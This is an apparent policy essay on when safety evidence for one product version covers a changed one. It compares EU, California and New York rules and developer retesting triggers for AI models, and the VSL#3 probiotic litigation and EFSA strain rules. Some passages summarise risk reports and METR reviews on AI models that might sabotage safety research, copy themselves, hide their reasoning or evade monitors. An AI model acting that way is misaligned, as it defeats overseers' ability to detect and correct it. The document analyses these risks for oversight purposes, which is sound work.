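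A plan for the ranking tool might allow monthly retraining on new applications as long as accuracy on a fixed test stays above 90% and no age group falls more than two points below the average. The plan would cover an update that scores 92% overall with a one-point gap, but not one that scores 94% with a five-point gap. The second update would need a new assessment if the gap affected compliance.

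The exemption mentions only systems that continue to learn, but the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. A provider that retrains its system by hand every quarter could therefore argue that its planned updates don't need a new assessment either. It is less clear how detailed the plan must be. A provider that writes "We will update the underlying model from time to time" has foreseen a change, but has given an assessor nothing to evaluate, and accepting such a plan would make the rule meaningless.

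Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

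## California's rule on substantially modified models and developers' own retesting rules

California's rule for changed models is much shorter than the European Union's and requires less. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new AI model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified" or set any tests that a changed model must undergo, leaving both to policies that developers write themselves.

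### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes compute used for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds after the original run, so later updates can push a model over the threshold.

The Act is about catastrophic risk. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says this covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably fall outside this definition, however much it changed the model.

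The developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys the model. All frontier developers must give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The law firm ZwillGen notes that these companies have extra duties throughout the Act. A system card that contains all the required information meets the reporting requirement.

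Nothing on California's list requires developers to identify a checkpoint or configuration. OpenAI's original o1 card, which barely mentioned that its risk ratings came from a near-final checkpoint, might well have met the requirements. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, signatories describe each version on the market.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore use a powerful new model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. Large developers do, however, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

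SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

This ban could apply to a badly scoped claim. Suppose a company tests a near-final checkpoint, trains it for another week, and announces that the released model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. If the claim turns out to be false, the company can still rely on an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It would have a decent defence if it had compared the two versions, and a weaker one if it had only assumed they were alike.

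The ban has two gaps. It covers only catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't apply to Meta advertising an unreleased model's LMArena rating. It also prohibits making false statements but doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was true when published and no longer describes the product accurately.

### Who decides what counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, which leaves the company to define when it must report again. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so "substantially modified" has no definition for them.

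A large developer must still comply with the framework it has published, and the attorney general can penalise it if it doesn't. But the developer can also change the framework. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, a developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act doesn't define "material modification" either.

It is also unclear whether a new configuration can count as a substantial modification. In the notation used earlier, the EU's Code covers changes to both the parameters *w* and the configuration *c*. SB 53 refers to a modified version of a *model*, and its compute rule lists "other material modifications" alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests the drafters had *w* in mind. On that reading, GPT-5.4 Pro didn't need its own report, since it probably ran GPT-5.4 Thinking's parameters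 in a better scaffold. A framework could define substantial modification more broadly, and it should, because users get the scaffold too.

OpenAI's 2026 releases give some idea of which model changes it reports on in detail. It announced the March change to GPT-5.3 Instant's tone in one sentence, but published a system-card addendum for the October update to GPT-6 Luna. This would fit a policy of reporting on changes in capability or safeguards but not in style. It could equally be ordinary publishing habit, because a system card can satisfy SB 53 without mentioning the law. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a model is over the law's compute threshold.

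No public enforcement action so far appears to have depended on the meaning of "substantially modified." In the best-known early complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. A dispute about "substantially modified" would probably also be about how to interpret a sentence the company wrote.

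It also matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic has a long-standing voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised the compliance framework as weaker and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployments. In the exchange that followed, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If California enforces only the compliance framework, a stricter retesting rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy may be just a voluntary promise.

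### New York's RAISE Act

New York will have nearly the same rule from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments brought the act close to SB 53. Under the amended act, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

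New York also copied California in not defining a substantial modification. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a large developer's framework has to cover when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This is a little awkward, because Hochul had complained that the original bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity".

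New York could fix this through regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department could, for instance, count a new tool or a large increase in computation per answer as a substantial modification. Companies would rather write one report than two, so a clear rule in New York would probably become the working definition in California as well.

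The other differences matter less for changed models. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it also requires disclosures about ownership.

### Retesting triggers in developers' own policies

Developers had retesting rules before either state had a law. The early rules were numerical and mostly based on "effective compute". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this as an estimate of the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. A model improved by a better training method therefore counts as having more effective compute, even if training it took no more actual computation.

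The table compares earlier and later policies from three companies.

| Policy | Capability or compute | Elapsed time | Change of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute | Every 3 months | No separate trigger |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Fourfold increase since the last full assessment | 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and better prompting methods | No separate trigger |
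| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No fixed multiple | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Left to judgement |
| OpenAI, first version (December 2023) | Every twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | No number |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | A new frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | None | Allowing fine-tuning, publishing the parameters, or adding major features |
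| Google DeepMind, first version (May 2024) | Every sixfold increase in effective compute | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No number |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | "Meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance | None | First external release of a new model |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, rather than with its immediate predecessor. This is useful because small updates can add up. Three updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.6 multiply it by about 4.1 in total, so the third would pass the policy's fourfold threshold and trigger a new assessment. The EU's Code doesn't clearly require this kind of comparison.

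The fourfold rule relies on the developer's own estimate of effective compute, which outsiders can't check. It also doesn't cover a model that gets internet access or loses its filters, since neither change requires training. OpenAI's 2025 triggers are better on this point because they include deployment changes that can make an existing report inapplicable. But their use of the word "unexpectedly" is a weakness, because a company has to run some tests to discover that an update improved the model more than it expected.

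Google DeepMind gives a reason for retesting that is close to the EU's. It says a material change in capabilities may mean that the justification for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", the same words the Code uses for its trigger.

Anthropic moved furthest from fixed triggers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. He writes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the policy depends mainly on trust. He counts the regular Risk Reports among the few commitments that seem to matter. These reports cover the company's overall risk instead of one product's. METR (2026) also prefers this approach to assessments tied to a single release. The approach has a clear advantage for models that a company uses internally and may never sell.

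A fixed reporting schedule is a poor substitute for a capability trigger, though, when progress speeds up. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-month interval now allows about as much change as a year used to. A sensible rule would require a report at least every six months, and an earlier one whenever a model is clearly more capable than the last one assessed.

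Anthropic sometimes does this. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, less than two months after its first regular Risk Report. Three days later, it corrected the scope of two claims. It clarified that one passage covered only risks from failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. Another passage had described red-teaming of the monitoring system, but the testers had attacked only one key component. A dated changelog at the front of the document lists both corrections.

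### From Opus 4 to the July 2026 models

In its risk reports, Anthropic claims that its models' misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe, which is much harder to support than a benchmark score. The risks include a model sabotaging safety research or secretly copying itself to other computers. Anthropic has specified which models the claim covers in several ways.

The first was a pilot on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) set an evidence cutoff of August 20, 2025 and finished the report on October 26. It argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4:

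- was unreliable at complex tasks, especially ones that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work
- couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks
- was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next

The first two claims are about limits on the model's capabilities, and the third is about its goals. METR agreed with the first and mostly agreed with the other two. It thought Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't reveal. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

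Anthropic extended the conclusion to future models within a stated "scope of applicability", and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within it. This is the kind of bridging evidence that the o1 card lacked, but the public couldn't inspect it. Anthropic redacted its estimate of the growth in effective compute and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. METR thought these redactions were justified and said they were the only ones that mattered to its assessment. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment that the conclusion still holds for Opus 4.1.

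The premise about tens of minutes was soon out of date. By June 2026, METR was reporting that current agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, on tasks that would take people weeks. Success on this one kind of task doesn't prove general reliability, but the 2025 argument no longer applied to the models of mid-2026.

Anthropic's February 2026 report set a simpler limit. Its section on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", which excluded Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. As in Anthropic's later argument for Opus 5, such a limit can cover weaker models but not stronger ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

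### The August 2026 report and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic had no plan to release it. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

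Anthropic's case for "low" rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concern the models' aims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment in a model, partly because of its experience with earlier models. A further group concerns monitoring and other safeguards. If a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic thinks these safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

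METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would think.

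So Anthropic and METR agree on the word "low" but disagree about how much each part of the argument supports it. This matters little for the July models and a great deal for the next ones. A simplified calculation shows why. Let *m* be the probability that a model is seriously misaligned, *a* the probability that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and *s* the probability that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is then

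*R* = *m* × *a* × *s*

With the invented values *m* = 5%, *a* = 1% and *s* = 50%, the risk is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. If a new model has the same alignment and safeguards but is more capable, so that *a* rises to 20%, the risk becomes 0.5%, or 1 in 200. To get back to the old figure, the developer would have to cut *s* from 50% to 2.5%, which would be harder than before because a more capable model is also likely to be better at evading monitors.

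Evidence about *a* is useful because *m* and *s* can't be more than 1, so *R* can't be more than *a*. If a model clearly can't carry out the sabotage, we don't need to know whether it aims to. As *a* grows, this limit offers less protection, and the developer needs good evidence about *m* or *s*, which METR found lacking.

If low risk had rested mainly on tested safeguards, Anthropic could reuse much of the argument for a new model by using that model to attack the same monitors again. A premise about limited capability can't be reused this way, because the new model's greater capability makes that premise doubtful. The low-risk claim therefore lapses until someone assesses the new model. The new model may still be low risk, but the July result no longer shows that.

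Because the August report includes Model 2, the July claim could still cover a later release such as Claude Fable 5.2 if that release is no more capable than Model 2 at the tasks that matter for sabotage. Anthropic would have to show this task by task. A small difference in training compute wouldn't be enough, because the report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

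METR reached a similar view on a second risk, that AI could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. This time METR had extensive access to internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after July 15, a long time for a claim that depends on what models can't yet do.

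A good lapse condition would specify the point at which the capability premise stops holding. METR suggested something close to this in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to state the length of task on which a model couldn't hide its reasoning. If that length were given in hours, Anthropic could test each new model against it before using the model internally. METR also wanted the report to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it came out differently.

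Some of the evidence for an older model can't exist for its successor at release. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in March, it relied partly on the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An internal model like Model 2 won't have a record of public use unless Anthropic releases it.

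## VSL#3, a probiotic advertised with studies of an earlier formula

Companies outside AI also change a product while keeping its name, and courts have had to decide what they may then claim about it. VSL#3 is a probiotic, a product made of live bacteria, that people take for bowel disorders such as ulcerative colitis. It sold well largely because clinical studies supported it. In 2016 the company that owned the name began using it for a different formula, and the formula from the studies went on sale under another name. The resulting lawsuits have lasted more than ten years.

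### How the name and the formula separated

Claudio De Simone, an Italian professor, developed a mix of eight bacterial strains in the 1990s with two other scientists. According to *Claudio De Simone v. Alfasigma USA, Inc* (2021), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, he founded VSL Pharmaceuticals in 2000 with two brothers from the Cavazza family, who owned an Italian drug group. De Simone transferred the trademark "VSL#3" to the company but kept ownership of the formula, licensing the company the patent and the know-how for making the product.

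De Simone later fell out with the Cavazzas. He resigned as VSL's chief executive in November 2014 and took the formula to a new company, ExeGi Pharma. VSL's supply from Danisco, the American manufacturer, ended on January 31, 2016. VSL had scientists reverse-engineer the product and moved production to Italy. ExeGi launched the original formula as Visbiome on February 1.

| Period | Sold as VSL#3 | Sold as Visbiome |
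|---|---|---|
| Mid-2002 to January 2016 | Original formula, made by Danisco | Not yet on sale |
| February 2016 until stocks ran out | Original formula, from stock | Original formula |
| By July 2016 | Italian-made version | Original formula |

In February 2016, the Visbiome website said De Simone's formulation was "now exclusively available" from ExeGi. A judge found the claim likely to be false because VSL had stockpiled Danisco's product, which was the same formulation, and was still selling it in March. In 2018, after that stock was gone, he let ExeGi make much the same claim.

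### Studies that ExeGi couldn't cite

The first rulings limited what De Simone's side could say. In November 2015 Judge Theodore Chuang, of the federal trial court in Maryland, barred ExeGi from calling Visbiome "the same" as VSL#3 and from labelling clinical studies "Reported as VSL#3". He allowed the company to state once that Visbiome had the same strains in the same proportions as VSL#3 "as produced before" a stated date, alongside a disclaimer that the two companies were unconnected.

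ExeGi used this sentence or something close to it at least eight times on its website, which mentioned VSL#3 more than 100 times. The site also listed 45 clinical trials, 14 of them with "VSL#3" in the title. In *De Simone v. VSL Pharmaceuticals, Inc. et al* (D. Md. 2016), Chuang told ExeGi to stop listing studies with that name in the title and to stop describing them as studies of De Simone's formulation. He wrote that even if Visbiome was scientifically the formulation in those trials, ExeGi couldn't use this as an excuse "to erode VSL's trademark".

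Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who blogs about false advertising and later filed a brief in the appeal, thought the order violated the First Amendment's protection of truthful speech. Both sides seemed to agree that the studies had tested the original formula, whether or not their titles named it. A study's title couldn't change whether its results applied to that formula. She added that "eroding" a trademark isn't an offence under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. She thought the judge had confused the question of who makes Visbiome with the question of what is in it.

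She was right about the evidence. Chuang did have a problem, since staff at three doctors' offices came away from ExeGi's sales calls believing VSL#3 had been discontinued or renamed. But a short note beside the list of studies could have explained the connection without implying that the companies were linked. He had already banned "Reported as VSL#3," which was about the shortest accurate note possible.

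By September 2018, VSL#3 contained the Italian version, and ExeGi asked Chuang to lift the restrictions. He let ExeGi claim to be the exclusive provider of De Simone's formulation, as long as it presented this as its own belief and mentioned the lawsuit. He did so partly because VSL hadn't submitted a published study showing that the two current products were identical or even functionally equivalent. But he kept the ban on citing studies with "VSL#3" in the title, although the product they described was still on sale. Tushnet pointed out that ExeGi would now infringe a trademark by citing those studies accurately, while VSL might be advertising falsely if it cited them. She later called this result "perverse".

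### The evidence on whether the products matched

The case went to trial in late 2018. ExeGi had accused Leadiant and Alfasigma, successive US distributors of VSL#3, of false advertising. Alfasigma had said on a webpage that the Italian product kept "the original proprietary mix of eight strains". Leadiant's predecessor had written to hundreds of doctors that VSL#3 contained the same bacteria "in the same proportions that you have come to expect".

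Chuang reviewed the evidence in the District of Maryland's *De Simone v. VSL Pharmaceuticals* (2019):

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Genetic analysis by ExeGi's expert Patrick Gillevet | Seven live strains in the Italian version, not eight |
| Gillevet's fermentation analysis | The two products would break down compounds differently |
| Protein analysis by Christian Loch, also for ExeGi | About 1,000 of some 4,000 proteins differed |
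| VSL's filings with Health Canada | Eight strains listed in 2013, seven in 2018 |
| Testimony of VSL's chief executive, Luca Guarna | VSL's scientists could measure the amount of each strain only to within 30% |
| Testimony of Rodolphe Barrangou, the defence's expert | Eight strains, in ratios "indistinguishable within one percent" |

The filings and Guarna's testimony are especially damaging because they came from VSL itself. With a 30% margin of error, a strain the scientists measured at 20 units could have been anywhere from about 14 to 26. VSL didn't have the original recipe, so it had no basis for promising the same proportions. Barrangou's figure is much closer, but he didn't testify that the Italian ratios matched the original mix.

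Barrangou also pointed out that VSL#3's composition had varied over the years. A Danisco scientist explained that the company added extra bacteria to make up for those that would die before reaching customers, and that its estimates of how many to add had changed. The intended ratio had stayed the same. Adjusting the amount of extra bacteria is different from making the product without knowing the recipe.

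Most of this evidence came from laboratory tests and documents, and it doesn't show that the Italian version worked less well in patients. Chuang noted that nothing definitively established that the new version was unsafe or ineffective "for all of its users". Tushnet asked whether anyone would be happy with a switch that failed a quarter of users. But the advertisements claimed that the composition was the same, and evidence about composition is enough to refute that.

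Alessio Fasano, a Harvard gastroenterologist who testified for ExeGi, thought that claiming continuity with the earlier formula would require testing the new version's efficacy. VSL lacked this bridging evidence, which it would have needed to claim that the new version worked as well.

The defence also argued that a scientific statement can't be "literally false" while any reasonable expert supports it, so Barrangou's support was enough to win. Chuang told the jury that a statement isn't literally false if qualified experts *reasonably* disagree about it, and left them to decide whether this disagreement was reasonable. The Fourth Circuit agreed that a company doesn't escape liability just by finding an expert. Tushnet, in *4th Circuit continues its Lanham Act frolic*, argued that the question should be whether the statement was more likely false than true. Her test seems better, because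 a competent expert can reasonably hold a view that turns out to be wrong.

### The verdict and the injunction

On November 20, 2018, the jury found for De Simone and ExeGi on every claim. It awarded ExeGi $15 million from Alfasigma for falsely advertising the new formula as the old one. ExeGi had asked for $27.8 million in profits. De Simone got $2,046,606 because VSL and Leadiant had kept selling his original formula after he ended their licence. These two awards make up the $17,046,606 usually given as the total. The jury also awarded De Simone $967,435 for breach of contract, which wasn't part of the appeal. The law firm Proskauer includes that award when it describes the verdict as $18 million.

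Chuang issued a permanent injunction on June 20, 2019. It barred Alfasigma and Leadiant from stating or suggesting to American consumers that Italian VSL#3 still contained the original formula, and from citing studies of the old formula as "relevant or applicable" to the new one. In the District of Maryland's *De Simone v. VSL Pharmaceuticals, Inc. et al* (2019), he explained that he would not order corrective advertising because it would have forced the companies to promote a competitor's product, so they didn't have to tell customers that the formula had changed.

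On February 17, 2021, the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict, the damages and the first part of the injunction, but struck out the second part as too broad. The first part already stopped the companies from citing the old studies as though they had been done on the Italian product, so the second part was unnecessary if it did only that. Barring the companies from calling the studies relevant went too far, because they could do so without claiming that the products were the same.

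This distinction is sensible, and Chuang had already dealt with an example of it. VSL#3's information sheet described its ingredients as "Generally Recognized as Safe". The District of Maryland (2020) explains that this description was based on a review of the Italian version. The review apparently relied partly on studies of the old formula, because the ingredients overlapped substantially. Chuang allowed the description. Studies of an old formula can be good evidence that shared ingredients are safe, but they are much weaker evidence that a different mix of them treats colitis.

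After the Fourth Circuit's ruling, the company could presumably have published a statement such as "Trials of an earlier formula sold under this name found a benefit in ulcerative colitis. The current formula contains many of the same bacteria but was not used in those trials." Instead, Guarna emailed people in the probiotic field to say that the old studies could be cited "without restriction or threat of contempt". Chuang called this a gross misrepresentation in *De Simone v. VSL Pharmaceuticals, Inc. et al* (District of Maryland, 2021). The companies still couldn't cite the studies as though they had been done on the Italian version.

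### True statements that became misleading

Some of the claims that broke the injunction may have been true when the company first made them. In 2019 the captions of several YouTube videos still called VSL#3 "clinically proven", and some dated from when it contained the original formula. Chuang ruled that they now violated the injunction. The companies hadn't identified any studies showing that the Italian version worked, so "clinically proven" could only refer to studies of the old one.

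The word "generic" also became misleading after VSL#3's formula changed. ExeGi called Visbiome a generic version of VSL#3 in 2015, when the two had the same formula. Guarna called it generic in a 2019 press release, wrongly implying that they still did.

Chuang held VSL and Alfasigma in contempt, and the Fourth Circuit upheld his order in *Claudio De Simone v. VSL Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2022). Two customers had said they kept taking VSL#3 after the switch because none of its marketing mentioned the new formula. Only the injunction required the companies to take down the old captions.

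The injunction didn't stop Alfasigma from answering a question about VSL#3's formula with a statement that was true only of its name. When a customer asked on Facebook whether VSL#3 was still the "original formula", Alfasigma directed the customer to a fact sheet, which said that VSL#3 "continues to be sold under the same brand". Chuang found that this "dangerously skirts the line" but didn't cross it, because the statement was about the brand and not the contents.

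### Working out which product a study tested

The name "VSL#3" seemed precise enough when researchers put it in the titles of their papers, but in 2016 it stopped identifying what they had tested. The change didn't make the papers wrong, but readers now need to know who made the product and when, and ideally the batch number. The publication date doesn't reliably show which formula was tested, because a trial can take years to appear in print and VSL kept selling the old formula from stock after January 2016. Anyone who pools all the trials of "VSL#3" could be averaging the results of two different products.

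VSL countersued De Simone and ExeGi for, among other things, calling its current product "untested". Tushnet (2026), in *Probiotic throwdown continues w/factual dispute over clinical studies*, describes a July 2026 ruling. VSL cited 45 peer-reviewed publications on VSL#3 since 2016, while De Simone's side contended that the testing had used the old formula. The judge left that question for trial, but she found it literally true that VSL#3 had no "published, peer reviewed, controlled trials" behind it. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, which represented ExeGi, notes that this finding applies to the date of the statement. The finding is compatible with the 45 publications, since many of them may not be controlled trials.

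More precise identifiers can help, but they also have to be checked. Visbiome's packaging lists DSM codes, which a German culture collection assigns to samples of bacteria deposited with it. The codes could help a regulator that wants evidence about a particular strain. But ExeGi's manufacturer has never made Visbiome from the deposited samples, and VSL says at least three of them don't match the bacteria named on the packaging. De Simone's side blames contamination before the samples reached the collection. The judge allowed ExeGi to keep using the codes, mainly because VSL hadn't shown that consumers would know what they meant. Researchers would know, and might wrongly assume someone had checked the product against the samples.

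## What regulators accept as evidence about a strain, species or product

The courts in the VSL#3 case had to decide whether two products sold under one name were the same. Food and advertising regulators have to decide when evidence about one bacterium, plant extract or product can support a claim about another, and their answers depend on the type of claim. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) may presume that a bacterium is safe because its species has a good safety record, but it won't accept a health claim without evidence for that strain. Health Canada allows some mild health claims for whole species. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether an advertiser's studies fit the product on sale. It has also acted against two AI companies for accuracy claims made without adequate evidence.

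### Why strains of one species differ

A strain is a line of bacteria descended from one isolated sample. Biologists usually put two bacteria in the same species if the DNA they share matches at about 95% of positions or more. This is a loose standard, since humans and chimpanzees match at almost 99% of theirs. Two strains that match at 98% across three million shared positions still differ at 60,000 of them. The measure also excludes any gene that only one strain has.

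The dangerous *E. coli* strain O157:H7 has more than 1,300 genes that the harmless laboratory strain K-12 lacks, including genes for a toxin that can cause kidney failure. Companies have sold a third strain, Nissle 1917, as a probiotic for about a century. Strains of a harmless species can also behave differently in the gut. *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* GG (LGG) has hair-like structures that help it cling to the gut's mucus, while LC705, a strain of the same species, doesn't. These structures give LGG a way to stay in the gut longer, but they don't prove that LGG is better for anyone's health.

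Companies identify a strain by sequencing its whole genome, which EFSA (2025) requires for bacteria, yeasts, filamentous fungi and viruses. They can also deposit a sample in a culture collection, which assigns it an accession number (LGG's is ATCC 53103). For microbes that produce food enzymes, EFSA expects a certificate from a collection recognised under the Budapest Treaty, an international agreement on such deposits. Other scientists can check the company's strain against the deposited sample, but this helps only if the bacteria in the product match the deposit, as the dispute over Visbiome's codes showed.

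Unlike a model checkpoint, a strain can change while keeping the same name. *Non-characterised microorganisms related health claims* (2009), an opinion from EFSA's nutrition panel, points out that bacteria can change over time depending on how people grow them.

### How EFSA assesses a health claim

In the European Union, a company can't make a health claim for a food until the European Commission has authorised it. EFSA's nutrition panel first assesses the evidence by asking three questions:

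1. Has the applicant characterised the food or strain well enough to identify it?
2. Is the claimed effect well defined and good for health?
3. Do the studies show that the food causes the effect in the people the claim is aimed at?

If the answer to the first question is no, the panel can't tell which studies are relevant. In the 2009 opinion, it found that the data on a group of microorganisms were too poor to identify them. It required identification down to the strain because the observed effects "are species and strain specific".

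EFSA's 2009 advice to applicants covered the final product as well as the strain. According to NutraIngredients' *EFSA publishes probiotic guidance* (2009), applicants needed genetic typing by accepted methods, a name that followed the international code, and evidence that the product was consistent. A draft of the advice also said that inspectors should be able to verify that the food carrying a claim was the one authorised. *Outcome of Public Consultation on a draft FAQ* (2009) records a question about whether EFSA had the authority to require this. The aim is sensible because a company could otherwise win approval with one strain and sell another.

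The Finnish dairy group Valio, for example, applied to claim that its probiotic LGG MAX reduced gastrointestinal discomfort. The name covered two bacterial mixtures, A and B, and the panel found that Valio had sufficiently characterised only one of them (Bresson, Flynn and colleagues, *LGG® MAX and gastro-intestinal discomfort*).

The panel still looked at trials of both mixtures. In one trial, the groups didn't differ in abdominal pain, flatulence, rumbling, bowel habits or markers of inflammation. The panel also thought the trial had measured highly variable symptoms inaccurately and hadn't controlled well enough for diet and some medications after randomisation. (Randomisation should balance diet and medications at the start, so the objection about them matters mainly if the groups diverged later.) The panel discounted a trial of the uncharacterised mixture for similar reasons and considered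 Valio's other studies of limited value. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient for either mixture, as NutraIngredients' *Valio responds to EFSA negative probiotic claim opinion* (2008) reported.

So better genetic typing alone wouldn't have made the application succeed. But even if the trial of the uncharacterised mixture had been excellent, Valio would still have needed a reason to apply the result to the other mixture.

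The panel can know exactly which product the evidence is about and still reject a claim because the effect is poorly defined or the evidence is poor. Both happened with LGG. The panel rejected a claim about "gastro-intestinal health" because nobody had defined the effect well enough. Valio then sought a claim that LGG helps maintain defences against intestinal pathogens, and submitted 45 human studies and 41 others. *Lactobacillus rhamnosus GG and maintenance of defence against pathogenic gastrointestinal microorganisms*, the panel's opinion, accepts that Valio had sufficiently characterised the strain. But only one of five human intervention studies showed an effect on the development of gastrointestinal infections, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA rejects 86-study strong Valio probiotic gut health claim* (2011).

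### Species, plant part and extraction method

For plant products, EFSA asks for the plant's full scientific name, the part used and details of the preparation, including the extraction method. The root and leaf of the same plant contain different compounds, and alcohol extracts different compounds than water does. The description "contains echinacea" omits these details, much as a model's family name omits the specific version or checkpoint.

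The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, published in December 2022, has a similar example. Several good trials show that a botanical extract supports the immune system, but nobody knows which of its compounds produce this effect. An advertiser makes an extract from the same plant by another method, and its chemical profile is significantly different. The FTC's staff advise the advertiser not to rely on those trials alone.

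If scientists knew the active compound, the advertiser could measure the amount in each extract, which would be fairly cheap bridging evidence. Otherwise, the advertiser would need to show that the extracts' full chemical profiles match closely, or run a new trial. AI developers are usually in the second position because they rarely know which features of a model's parameters produced a test result.

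### Why EFSA can presume safety for a species

EFSA has a less demanding process for safety, called the qualified presumption of safety. Its scientists review a species' identity, what researchers know about it, any evidence of harm and its intended uses. If the species is added to EFSA's list, companies can skip much of the usual safety assessment for strains of it.

The company must still show that its own strain belongs to the listed species and meets any conditions attached to the listing. For example, the strain must not carry acquired genes for resistance to important antibiotics, and strains of some *Bacillus* species must not produce toxins. EFSA's 2025 guidance on microorganisms in the food chain also covers genetic modifications and environmental impact, according to Food Safety Magazine (2025).

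One good reason to treat safety differently from benefit is that the evidence for each covers different things. People have eaten many strains of the common yoghurt and cheese species for generations, which is some evidence about the safety of those species in general. A clinical trial usually tests one strain or mixture at one dose, and a benefit found there may depend on a gene that other strains lack.

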